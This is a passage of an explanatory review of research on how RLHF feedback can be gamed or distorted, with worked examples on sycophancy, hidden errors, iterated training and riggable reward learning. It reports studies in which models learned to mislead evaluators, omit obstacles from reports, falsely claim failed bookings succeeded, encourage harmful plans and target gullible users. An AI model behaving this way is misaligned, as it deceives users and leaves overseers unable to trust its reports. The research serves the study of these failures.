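*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach and proposes a shortcut for cases where the reward model would be no better than the evaluator at interpreting the visible material. The developer trains the reward model only on what the evaluator saw, then uses it to score complete histories. In the CUDA example, a reward model could learn from visible errors that failed installations are bad, then recognise a failure that was hidden from the evaluator but appears in the full record. In standard training, the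 model would instead receive the hidden error paired with the evaluator's mild verdict and could learn that hidden errors are acceptable. The shortcut relies on the reward model generalising correctly from partial records to full ones.

Some consequences of the AI's work may not have happened yet when the evaluator gives feedback. A user might approve a clear summary of a contract and discover months later that it missed a costly clause. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on feedback with simulated hindsight, distinguishes this problem of misprediction from the one Lang and colleagues study, in which everything of value to the user happens during the interaction. A full log would solve the CUDA problem, but it wouldn't show the evaluator these later consequences.

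Lang and colleagues also assume that the AI affects observations only by changing the state of the world. This assumption excludes AIs that describe their own results, such as one that manages investments and reports gains that didn't happen, or a booking assistant that presents a failed booking as a success.

### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

Experiments with people suggest that the basic worry is realistic. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF would make a model's mistakes harder to notice, even if no instructions or training data were designed to make it misleading. They used two small language models of about seven billion parameters each, one for answering questions and one for programming.

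In the first task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, a general one based on preferences from Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one based on people's judgements of similar arguments. In the second task, the model wrote Python programs and received a reward of 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the data set. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as the evaluators agreed with each other (0.63).

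Then 35 experienced readers, hired online, had up to three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with Python experience had up to ten minutes to judge each program. For each task, they judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions. They didn't know which model had produced each output, and they were paid more for correct judgments.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
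|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before → after | 41% → 48% | 43% → 59% | 31% → 46% |
| Approval of wrong outputs, before → after | 47% → 70% | 41% → 65% | 30% → 48% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The last row uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase cannot be due to the model getting different questions wrong.

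In Lang and colleagues' accounting, if a correct output scores 1 and a wrong one 0, approval minus accuracy is Ē⁺ − Ē⁻, and the rate of wrong verdicts is Ē⁺ + Ē⁻. If accuracy had stayed exactly level, these figures would mean that nearly all the extra wrong verdicts on programs were approvals of faulty code. With the task-specific reward for questions, they would mean that approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 percentage points and rejections of right answers by about 5. All three cases fit the definition of deceptive inflation relative to the starting model, but with the task-specific reward for questions, training also seems to have made good answers harder to recognise.

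Wen and colleagues checked some other explanations. Error rates rose for between 71 and 90 per cent of the evaluators, depending on the set-up, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people. Evaluators also did not make less effort. They used the full three minutes on answers from both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the other model's (558 seconds against 540). When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' mistakes misled people much less often, which suggests that the problem was the flawed reward and not RLHF itself.

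The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and its faulty programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 27 per cent of the data set's tests, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58 per cent but failed the evaluator's first test. This closely resembles the CUDA example, with a few simple tests in place of the log. The question-answering model invented statistics and quoted the passage selectively. The resemblance is weaker here because the evaluators had the passage and lacked only the time to check it, and because invented evidence gives the evaluator a new reason to approve as well as hiding a fault.

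The models were small and are now old, and evaluators with more time or better tools might have done better. Even so, the faults were not easy to detect by machine. A probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, was almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' model.

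Current models still leave problems out of their reports. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the system card's overview describes the obstacles as "known", so the models had apparently come across them and not reported them.

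A user who reads such a report is in much the same position as the evaluator with a quiet log. But the results don't show that human feedback caused the omissions, because they compare finished models that may differ in many ways. For example, OpenAI says that the new models use fewer output tokens, so they may leave out obstacles because their reports are shorter. To test whether feedback causes the omissions, a developer could train two copies of a model, one on ratings from people who saw only its reports and the other on ratings from people who also saw the obstacles. The developer could then compare how often each copy mentions the obstacles.

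## When the AI changes the answer a person gives

An AI can change a person's rating even if the person has seen all of its work. In the earlier example of a chatbot that ended each reply with a compliment, every user left a rating, yet measured satisfaction was three percentage points too high.

Y(1) is the answer a person gives under the AI's actual behaviour, and Y(0) is the answer the same person would have given under some reference behaviour, such as the same reply without the compliment. If the developer wants to know Y(0), a rating from someone who read the compliment gives Y(1) instead. Because the record contains a rating rather than a blank, nothing in it shows the developer that Y(0) is missing.

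### Splitting the error

Let R = 1 for people who leave a rating under the AI's actual behaviour. If the developer uses their average rating to estimate the average Y(0) of all users, the error is

E[Y(1) | R = 1] − E[Y(0)] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | R = 1] + (E[Y(0) | R = 1] − E[Y(0)])

where E means an average and "| R = 1" restricts it to people who left a rating. The first term on the right is the AI's influence on the respondents' answers. The term in brackets is the selection of respondents, which can cause an error even if the AI changes nobody's answer. The equation always holds, because it only adds and subtracts the respondents' average Y(0).

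Suppose 500 of 1,000 users would approve of a reply without the compliment. If 40 per cent of these users and 20 per cent of the other 500 leave a rating, there are 300 ratings, 200 from satisfied users and 100 from dissatisfied users. The compliment turns 30 of those 100 into thumbs-up.

| | Thumbs up | People | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users, no compliment (the target) | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
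| Respondents, no compliment | 200 | 300 | 66.7% |
| Respondents, with the compliment | 230 | 300 | 76.7% |

Selection adds 16.7 points and influence adds 10, for a total error of 26.7.

Getting a rating from everyone would remove the selection error but increase the influence error, because dissatisfied users would make up half of the respondents instead of a third. If the compliment still changed 30 per cent of the dissatisfied users' answers, 650 of 1,000 people would approve. The total error would fall to 15 points, all of it from influence.

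Knowing the response rates would not be enough either. A developer who knew both rates exactly would count each thumbs-up as 2.5 users and each thumbs-down as 5. This gives 575 satisfied users and 350 dissatisfied ones, or 62 per cent approval, which is too high because the 30 changed answers are counted as coming from satisfied users.

The two errors can also cancel out. Suppose dissatisfied users respond 40 per cent of the time, satisfied users 20 per cent, and the compliment changes a quarter of the dissatisfied users' answers. Then 150 of the 300 ratings are positive, and approval is exactly 50 per cent. If the developer persuades everyone to respond, approval rises to 62.5 per cent and the estimate gets worse.

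The split is useful only if the reference behaviour leaves the quality of the work unchanged. If the AI gives better advice, Y(1) should be higher than Y(0), and the developer would want to learn from the difference. Experiments on influence vary in how well they separate influence from quality.

### Judging the same thing differently

The AI's effect on a person's answer is easiest to isolate when people judge the same action under different conditions. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) recruited people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. For two rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the condition. In the third round, it always took the acceptable route, which avoided the forbidden squares but was longer than necessary. Participants rated every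 step on a slider from −50 to 50.

The first step of the third round got an average rating of 9.8 if the dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if it had behaved acceptably and −10.8 if it had behaved well. A learner could therefore earn praise for a mediocre action by starting with a worse one.

MacGlashan and colleagues saw this as a useful way to teach. They argued that people comment on how an action compares with the learner's current behaviour, and designed a learning algorithm, COACH, that interprets feedback this way. It relies on a quantity called the advantage:

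A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the value of taking action a in situation s, and V is the value of behaving as usual. If the bad, acceptable and good routes are worth 0, 5 and 10, the acceptable route has an advantage of 5 for a dog that usually behaves badly and −5 for one that usually behaves well. The ratings fit this pattern only partly. A dog that usually takes the acceptable route has an advantage of zero when it does so again, but trainers gave this dog the lowest average rating. The difference between its rating and the good dog's was not statistically significant.

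If trainers do rate actions this way, their ratings accurately show whether an action is better than usual. The error arises when the learner treats them as showing whether the action is good, which is what a standard reward model assumes.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change people's answers to suit the algorithm. They taught participants the rules and point values of a delivery game, so that everyone had the same known reward, then asked them to compare pairs of routes. Some algorithms assume that people prefer the route with more points, while others assume that people prefer the route with less regret, meaning that its decisions were closer to the best available. Points and regret can differ. For example, someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins gets a good outcome from a poor decision.

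| What the researchers did | People per group | Moved answers towards points? | Moved answers towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each route's points or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people to use one measure | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in one game, then tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed the wording of the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No significant effect |

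In the last of these experiments, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a follow-up involving chance, the researchers asked which path people would prefer to start with, hoping to move their answers towards a measure based on expected outcomes. The wording significantly moved their answers towards a measure based on regret instead.

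The significance tests treated each comparison as a separate observation, although each person made dozens. With nine or ten people per group, the smaller experiments are probably weaker evidence than their p-values suggest. The work also concerns sequences of actions, whereas the two assumptions mostly coincide for single chatbot replies. The difference between them could matter for AI agents that carry out long tasks.

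In most of the comparisons, the learned reward led to near-optimal play more often when people had been influenced. Influence can therefore bring recorded answers closer to what a developer needs. But an AI that words its own requests for feedback could use the same method to its own advantage. For example, a chatbot that had given a friendly but wrong answer would get better feedback by asking whether it had been pleasant to talk to than by asking whether it had been correct.

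### Agreement and approval

Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its users, is the best-studied way for a chatbot to win approval without doing better work. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict from an online forum, where readers had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that supported or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot over eight rounds of messages.

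| Effect of a sycophantic reply | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality, on a 7-point scale | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

Participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9 to 15 per cent higher. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues gave a single figure of 9 per cent because it did not include the experiment that varied the source. In that experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People rated the supposed AI lower, but its agreement influenced them just as much.

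Cheng and colleagues assigned the replies at random and collected ratings from the participants themselves, so the extra half-point or more does not come from satisfied users being more likely to respond. It is harder to say how much of the difference is undue influence, because the two replies gave different advice and people may reasonably have preferred one. But the sycophantic replies also made participants more confident that they had been right, and people would judge the advice partly by that belief. If a chatbot persuades someone that a quarrel was not their fault, they have good reason, from their own point of view, to approve of a chatbot that takes their side.

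The experiments had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies and found that people often read them as support. The measured effect is therefore the difference between support and criticism, and some of it could come from people disliking criticism.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed the objective version to put accuracy ahead of agreement, the soft sycophantic version to be supportive, and the hard sycophantic version to agree even at the expense of accuracy. The baseline version had no special instructions. They tested accuracy by repeatedly pressing each version to accept a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version and rated that version on five-point scales.

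| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | – | – |
| Baseline | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft sycophantic | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard sycophantic | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The most accurate version received lower ratings, but ratings did not differ significantly between the baseline and either sycophantic version, even though accuracy under pressure was 51 points lower for the hard sycophantic version than for the baseline. Training on ratings like these would probably move an objective model towards the baseline. The ratings would then do little to make it more sycophantic, but a developer could not rely on them to detect the change if it happened.

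The accuracy test and the discussions were different tasks, so people did not knowingly choose wrong answers. Naveed and Fain add that their instructions changed both tone and agreement, so either could explain the objective version's low ratings. Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately in their first experiment and found that a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on rated quality. This suggests that agreement was the cause, though advice on a personal conflict differs from a policy debate.

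Lower accuracy under pressure did not always cause measurable harm. In another experiment, 198 people drafted emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

### Training on feedback that an AI can game

In these experiments, the researchers chose how the AI would behave. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead tested whether training alone would produce manipulative behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play its users and rate its replies. They then trained it with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of comparisons, and repeated the process with new conversations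 from the updated model.

| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the plan | To encourage it |
| A booking fails, but the user cannot see the error | Hearing no bad news | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
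| A user asks a political question that reveals their views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on.

The recorded rating seems wrong in all four situations, but for different reasons. The failed booking is another case where the evaluator lacks information, and showing the user the error would fix it. The user who is already set on taking drugs has all the relevant information about the reply and approves of it anyway. The undecided user is the only one whose good rating results from the AI changing what they do, and therefore what they experience. Williams and colleagues accept that this last situation is unrealistic, because trying something harmful reliably led to a pleasant experience in it.

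They also considered a population in which few users would reward harmful encouragement. They first made only 2 per cent of users "gameable" and gave them background details suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users' harmful plans while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It still learned to do so when the gameable users' distinguishing details did not describe them as gullible.

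Such targeting would be hard to detect in averages, because even if approval among the gameable 2 per cent of users rose from 0 to 100 per cent, overall approval would rise by only two percentage points. Targeting works because the model can distinguish these users from the rest. If it had to treat everyone alike, encouraging harmful plans would please 2 per cent of users and put off the other 98 per cent. Paid evaluators are harder to target, since a model usually has no information about who will judge its output.

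The researchers tried two ways to prevent the behaviour. They first mixed in standard safety data, but this did little even when it made up 75 per cent of the training data. The safety data improved scores on tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer while still encouraging harmful plans. Those tests were a poor guide anyway, because many manipulative models scored no worse on them than the original model.

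Before each round of training, they then had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations that it judged harmful. This filter often helped. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. The filter is a form of selection, and once it had removed the lies, the subtler tactic was among the best-rated behaviour left in the training data.

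The results show what models can learn when feedback can be gamed, but not how common such feedback is, because no real users took part. Developers do train on users' ratings, as OpenAI did for the ChatGPT update that went wrong in April 2025, and Wen and colleagues' experiments with real evaluators make the general mechanism more credible. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Both families of models are now old, and Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective.

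### Whether there is a preference to be missing

In the missing-data view, Y(0) is a real answer that the developer failed to record. A critic could object that people often have no settled preference that the AI could distort, or have preferences that change for good reasons while they use the AI.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let a person's reward function depend on a "cognitive state" θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their judgements. The AI's actions can change θ. They say the AI has influenced the person if what happens to θ under the AI's policy differs from what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, whether the difference is for better or worse.

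In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now values each showing at −100, but a converted Bob would value it at 100. Suppose the AI does it three times. The total is −300 by Bob's original preferences, −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 if each showing counts as Bob judges it at the time, and 300 if Bob judges all three afterwards. Doing nothing is worth zero, so the AI did worse than nothing by the first total and better by the other two, and the developer could know all these judgements and still not know whether the AI had done well.

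Carroll and colleagues also show that the mathematics of their example fits a different story in which the influence seems desirable. For instance, the AI might persuade someone to take up a healthy habit that they dislike at first and later value. If the numbers were the same in both cases, no amount of data on how people's judgements change would distinguish the good case from the bad one.

Another version of the objection is that some ratings express no preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or made up their minds on the spot. They looked for similar behaviour in two public data sets of ratings on 100-point scales.

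Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM, a set of ratings of chatbot replies, where the same person rated the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person rated a chatbot's routine response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of these cases reflected no real preference and that 14 reflected preferences people had constructed on the spot. For example, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it could seem either balanced or evasive. These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, and the researchers classified each one partly by the content of the exchange.

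In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is. On three pairs of prompts that differed only in wording, 17 per cent of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and zero to another. People also may not remember what they preferred. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice when researchers swapped their choices.

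The inconsistency was partly systematic. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. But removing people also changes whose ratings are used, and may favour severe judges over careful ones, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The developer could therefore be reducing noise while adding a selection error. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

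Potential answers can accommodate some of this instability. If a person would choose response A over B in 75 per cent of ordinary contexts, their Y(0) can be a probability of 0.75 instead of a fixed choice. If flattery raises the probability to 0.9, its influence is 15 percentage points. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a weak preference can be defensible, but they are concerned that the same calculation would work for the ratings of "Hello". An AI could raise the average rating, and the developer could calculate the increase, but neither the original average nor the raised one would measure people's values.

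### Choosing the target preference

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count when preferences change. Six of them amount to different choices of target preference.

| Judgement that counts | Argument for it | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The person's before any influence | The AI should gain nothing by changing them | It can lock in views they would have outgrown |
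| The one they would have had without the AI | People can still change naturally | The AI gets no credit for helping them improve further |
| The person's at each moment | The person living through it decides | The AI can gain by making them easier to please |
| The person's afterwards | Hindsight is often better informed | The AI can gain by winning them over, however it does so |
| A privileged one, such as a fully informed judgement | Ignorance and bias don't count | Someone has to decide which judgement is correct |
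| Every one that the person could come to hold | The developer need not choose between them | It may allow only doing nothing |

The other two rules restrict the AI's planning. One forbids it to change how the person's preferences would otherwise have developed, which may leave it with almost no allowed actions. The other makes it consider only the next step, but it can still use influence that increases its reward immediately, such as clickbait.

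The judgement before influence is closest to the Y(0) in the compliment example, and works well there because people can judge a reply without being complimented. It is less suitable when the person has something to learn. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user currently approves of. If the user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage those patterns, even if the user would later have questioned them.

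This target also does not remove the incentive to change people. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will encourage him to become one. Once he is a poet, he will hate it, but according to his original preferences the AI should still keep him a poet.

Waiting for people's later judgement would catch some errors that an immediate rating misses. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary RLHF similar to training on this later judgement, because evaluators judge a response after reading it. But by then the AI has already had a chance to influence them. A longer wait may not help if the influence lasts. For example, an AI might soothe Alice's worries about her diet instead of helping her to eat well, and leave her truly satisfied.

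Regret is also a better sign of some kinds of influence than of others. Sharma and colleagues found that it was common among Claude users who had acted against their own values, but that most of those who had adopted false beliefs still held them. They found no cases in which Claude had demonstrably distorted someone's value judgements, but they could detect such distortion only if the user recognised it within the same conversation. A developer who relied on users' later endorsement would count everyone who never noticed the influence as satisfied.

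A fully informed judgement avoids this problem in principle, and developers can approximate one when the relevant information is limited. For example, they can show a user that a booking failed, or give an evaluator more time and all of a program's tests. For advice about a marriage, it is much less clear what full information would include, or whether the person would still have the same values after learning it.

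The choice of which judgement to estimate can matter more than the statistical method. Suppose 80 of 100 users approve of a chatbot's advice about a quarrel. Before talking to the chatbot, 60 of the 100 would have approved of such advice, 40 would approve if they also heard the other person's side, and 70 will approve a month later. The 80% approval rate is 20, 40 or 10 percentage points too high, depending on which of these judgements the developer wants.

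A statistician could reply that this is how causal analysis is supposed to work. Before estimating a drug's effect, researchers have to specify the outcome, when they will measure it and what they will compare the drug with. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar similarly begin their analysis of preference learning by defining the quantity to estimate as the expected answer to a given prompt and pair of responses. A developer could also specify how the AI behaves around those responses, what the evaluator knows and how long they have to think. For example, the target could be what users would say about a contract summary the next day, after reading the contract's main clauses, if the summary came without compliments. It then makes sense to ask whether the recorded answers are too high or too low, even if users had no opinion until someone asked.

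This reply seems right but incomplete. It answers the claim that influence is meaningless without a fixed preference, because comparing answers under two stated conditions doesn't require one. Stating the conditions also makes vague targets, such as what people "really" want, easier to spot. But the developer still has to justify the chosen conditions, and a target can be precise but bad, such as "what Bob says after the third conspiracy theory".

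Every reference behaviour may also influence people in some way. In Cheng and colleagues' trials, people read neutral replies as support. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to keep their control question neutral, but every wording they used drew attention to something. Y(0) is therefore better understood as the answer a person would give under conditions the developer is prepared to defend than as the answer they would give without any influence.

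Sometimes the developer can avoid the choice because the plausible targets agree. A traveller whose chatbot falsely confirmed a flight would object if they knew the facts, and will object when they reach the airport. Carroll and colleagues turn this idea into a formal test. An AI's policy is "unambiguously desirable" if

expected reward under θ of the AI's policy ≥ expected reward under θ of doing nothing, for every θ that the person could reach

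They then look for a policy that passes the test and can't be improved on for one θ without doing worse for another. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes, which many people would accept. But an AI tutor could fail the same test if its pupil starts out hating mathematics and ends up enjoying it, since the pupil's original preferences would count against every lesson.

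## When the AI is trained repeatedly on feedback it has shaped

When developers train a model in rounds, a behaviour that raises ratings becomes more common in the replies that people rate next, and so does any error it causes. The feedback process is a fixed source of error in a single data set, but over many rounds training can push that process towards whatever produces the highest reward.

### How a small error grows

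Suppose a chatbot at first ends one reply in ten with a compliment. The compliment doesn't change the advice, but it raises the share of users who give the reply a thumbs-up from 50 to 55 per cent. A reward model that predicts the log-odds of a thumbs-up will score replies with a compliment ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2, higher than those without.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what standard training does with a gap like this. If τ is the constant that multiplies the penalty for changing the model, the ideal result of one round is

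new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(reward / τ)

With τ = 1, each round multiplies the odds of a compliment by about 1.22.

| Rounds of training | Replies with a compliment | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 51.2% |
| 10 | 45% | 52.3% |
| 20 | 86% | 54.3% |

Without compliments, approval would be 50 per cent in every round. The error therefore grows from 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points, while the developer sees what looks like steady improvement.

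These figures assume that each round's penalty applies to changes from the previous round's model. If the developer always measured changes from the original model, the share of replies with compliments would rise to 12 per cent in the first round and stay there, as long as people's reactions didn't change. Shapira and colleagues show that the shift is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of replies that already have the feature, so training of this kind can't increase compliments in a model that never gives them.

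However, people's reactions may well change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users who pick their favourite from several outputs. The next model trains on the picks, and the users' tastes then drift towards what that model typically produces. If the models train only on these picks, an output that starts far enough ahead, both in how often the model produces it and in how well it suits current tastes, eventually crowds out all the others. By then users really do prefer it, so even their honest ratings are weak evidence of what they would have preferred without the model. Mixing in enough outside data in every round leads to a single stable outcome wherever the process starts, but how good that outcome is depends on which outside data the developer chooses.

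Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about repetition. In his basic model, the outcome that people produce has a stable part s, such as the quality of a video, plus b times the current model's prediction f. A platform that predicts a long watch time will show the video more prominently, for example, which makes the prediction partly come true. Retraining then gives

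f_new = (s + b × f_old) / (1 + δ)

where δ is the strength of a penalty on large predictions. Each round multiplies the distance from the final value by b / (1 + δ). If b is 0.5 and there is no penalty, the distance halves each time. If b is 1.2, it grows by a fifth, but setting δ to 1 makes it shrink by 40 per cent a round instead. When b is the same for everything the model scores, the final predictions are proportional to s, so they rank everything correctly even if the model's influence is strong.

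The ranking can go wrong when some behaviours influence people more than others. Suppose a plain style has s = 1 and b = 0, and a flattering style has s = 0.8 and b = 0.5. Without a penalty, their scores settle at 1 and 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, so retraining converges on the worse style. Here, any δ above 1.5 would restore the right order, but a developer would need to know how strong the influence is to choose δ. Hardt shows how to estimate b from two successive changes in the model, provided s and b stay the same between rounds.

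Experiments on real language models give some reason for concern. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), four rounds of online preference learning with a standard method raised a model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, from 7.6 to 13.1 per cent. Over the same rounds, models trained with standard methods became notably worse at telling which of two replies was more honest or more harmless. These declines could have causes other than the model's influence on its judges.

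### Planning and selection

An AI could shape its feedback by predicting the effects of its actions and choosing actions accordingly. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal assistant that gets its user hooked on games because the user's preferences then become easier to satisfy. But the same behaviour could spread without any plan. If versions of the assistant that happen to recommend more games get higher ratings from their users, a training procedure that keeps the best-rated versions will favour them.

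*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether a learner will accept more error now to make later data easier to predict. In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best prediction for both is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes easy to predict. The high prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces error later. A learner passes if it doesn't make this trade. Training only on immediate error doesn't reward the trade, and learners trained in the ordinary way passed.

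The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best. This often made the learners fail the test. Each learner was still trained only on its immediate error, but the replacement step compared results over a longer period, so it favoured learners that had made their own future task easier. In a simulated news recommender, adding population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

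Making an AI short-sighted may therefore not be enough if developers choose between versions using later feedback. Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment so that none stayed to benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender. In the earlier simulations by Williams and colleagues, selection was also enough to produce manipulation, which appeared within a few rounds of training on gameable ratings.

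### The child who asks a parent

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies the planning case, in which the agent knows how its reward function will depend on what it sees and chooses its actions accordingly. A reward function assigns a number to each complete history of actions and observations. In the paper's running example, a child has to ask one parent whether to pursue the banker reward or the doctor reward, and the parent's answer decides which. Becoming a banker is easier, so the banker reward is worth 10 and the doctor reward 1.

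Whether the child can manipulate this process depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Expected reward, asking mother | Expected reward, asking father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, banker or doctor with equal probability | 5.5 | 5.5 | uninfluenceable |
| Each says banker or doctor with equal probability, independently | 5.5 | 5.5 | unriggable but influenceable |
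| Mother says banker and father says doctor, for certain | 10 | 1 | riggable |

In the last row, the child can choose the banker reward by asking the mother. The child would do so even if asking her lowered the reward by 1 under both reward functions, since 9 is still more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, because asking the father would have given more reward under either function. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this.

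The formal definitions use an environment μ, which is a full description of how the world would respond to any action, including what each parent would say. A learning process is uninfluenceable if there are fixed probabilities P(R | μ) of each reward function R in each environment, such that for every complete history h

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ

The agent's actions can then reveal which environment it is in, but the environment settles which reward is right.

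To define unriggable, let e(h) be the average of the reward functions that the agent might learn after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any point in the interaction,

Σ P(h | history so far, π) × e(h), summed over all complete histories h

is the same for every policy π. In the first two rows of the table, the sum is half the banker reward plus half the doctor reward whichever parent the child asks.

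The second row fails the stronger definition because of the environment in which the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. If the child asks the mother and she says banker, the banker reward becomes certain, so it must be the right reward in every environment compatible with her answer, including this one. But if the child asks the father and he says doctor, the doctor reward must be right in this environment for the same reason. No fixed probabilities can satisfy both requirements.

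### Why a constant expectation is not enough

If a process is unriggable, the expected learned reward is a martingale, a quantity whose present value always equals the average of its possible next values:

e(now) = Σ P(o | a) × e(after a and o), summed over the observations o, for every action a

In the second row, the child starts with half the banker reward and half the doctor reward, and ends up with one or the other with equal probability. The average stays the same whichever question is asked. This is also true of Bayesian learning, because someone who expects the evidence to raise their estimate should already have raised it.

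However, the average can stay constant even when the agent reverses its reward function for every outcome. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that will play chess as white if a coin lands heads and as black if it lands tails. It is meant to be rewarded when its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. It gets the "white wins" function with probability one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But if it swaps, it is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

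Armstrong and colleagues' Theorem 4 says that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, on a large enough set of environments, with the same probabilities of observations and the same expected learned reward after every history. An agent maximising expected reward would behave identically under both. For the independent parents, one such process assigns the following rewards:

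- both parents would say banker: 1.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 14.5;
- they would disagree: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5;
- both would say doctor: 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −3.5.

If the mother says banker, the first two cases are equally likely and their rewards average 10, as they should. If she says doctor, the last two average 1. The theorem is correct, but the matching process can require strange rewards, such as 1.5 times the doctor reward minus half the banker reward. Few people would accept this as what the parents meant. A developer who wants a particular reward in each environment has to check directly that the process produces it.

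### Learning what the answer would have been

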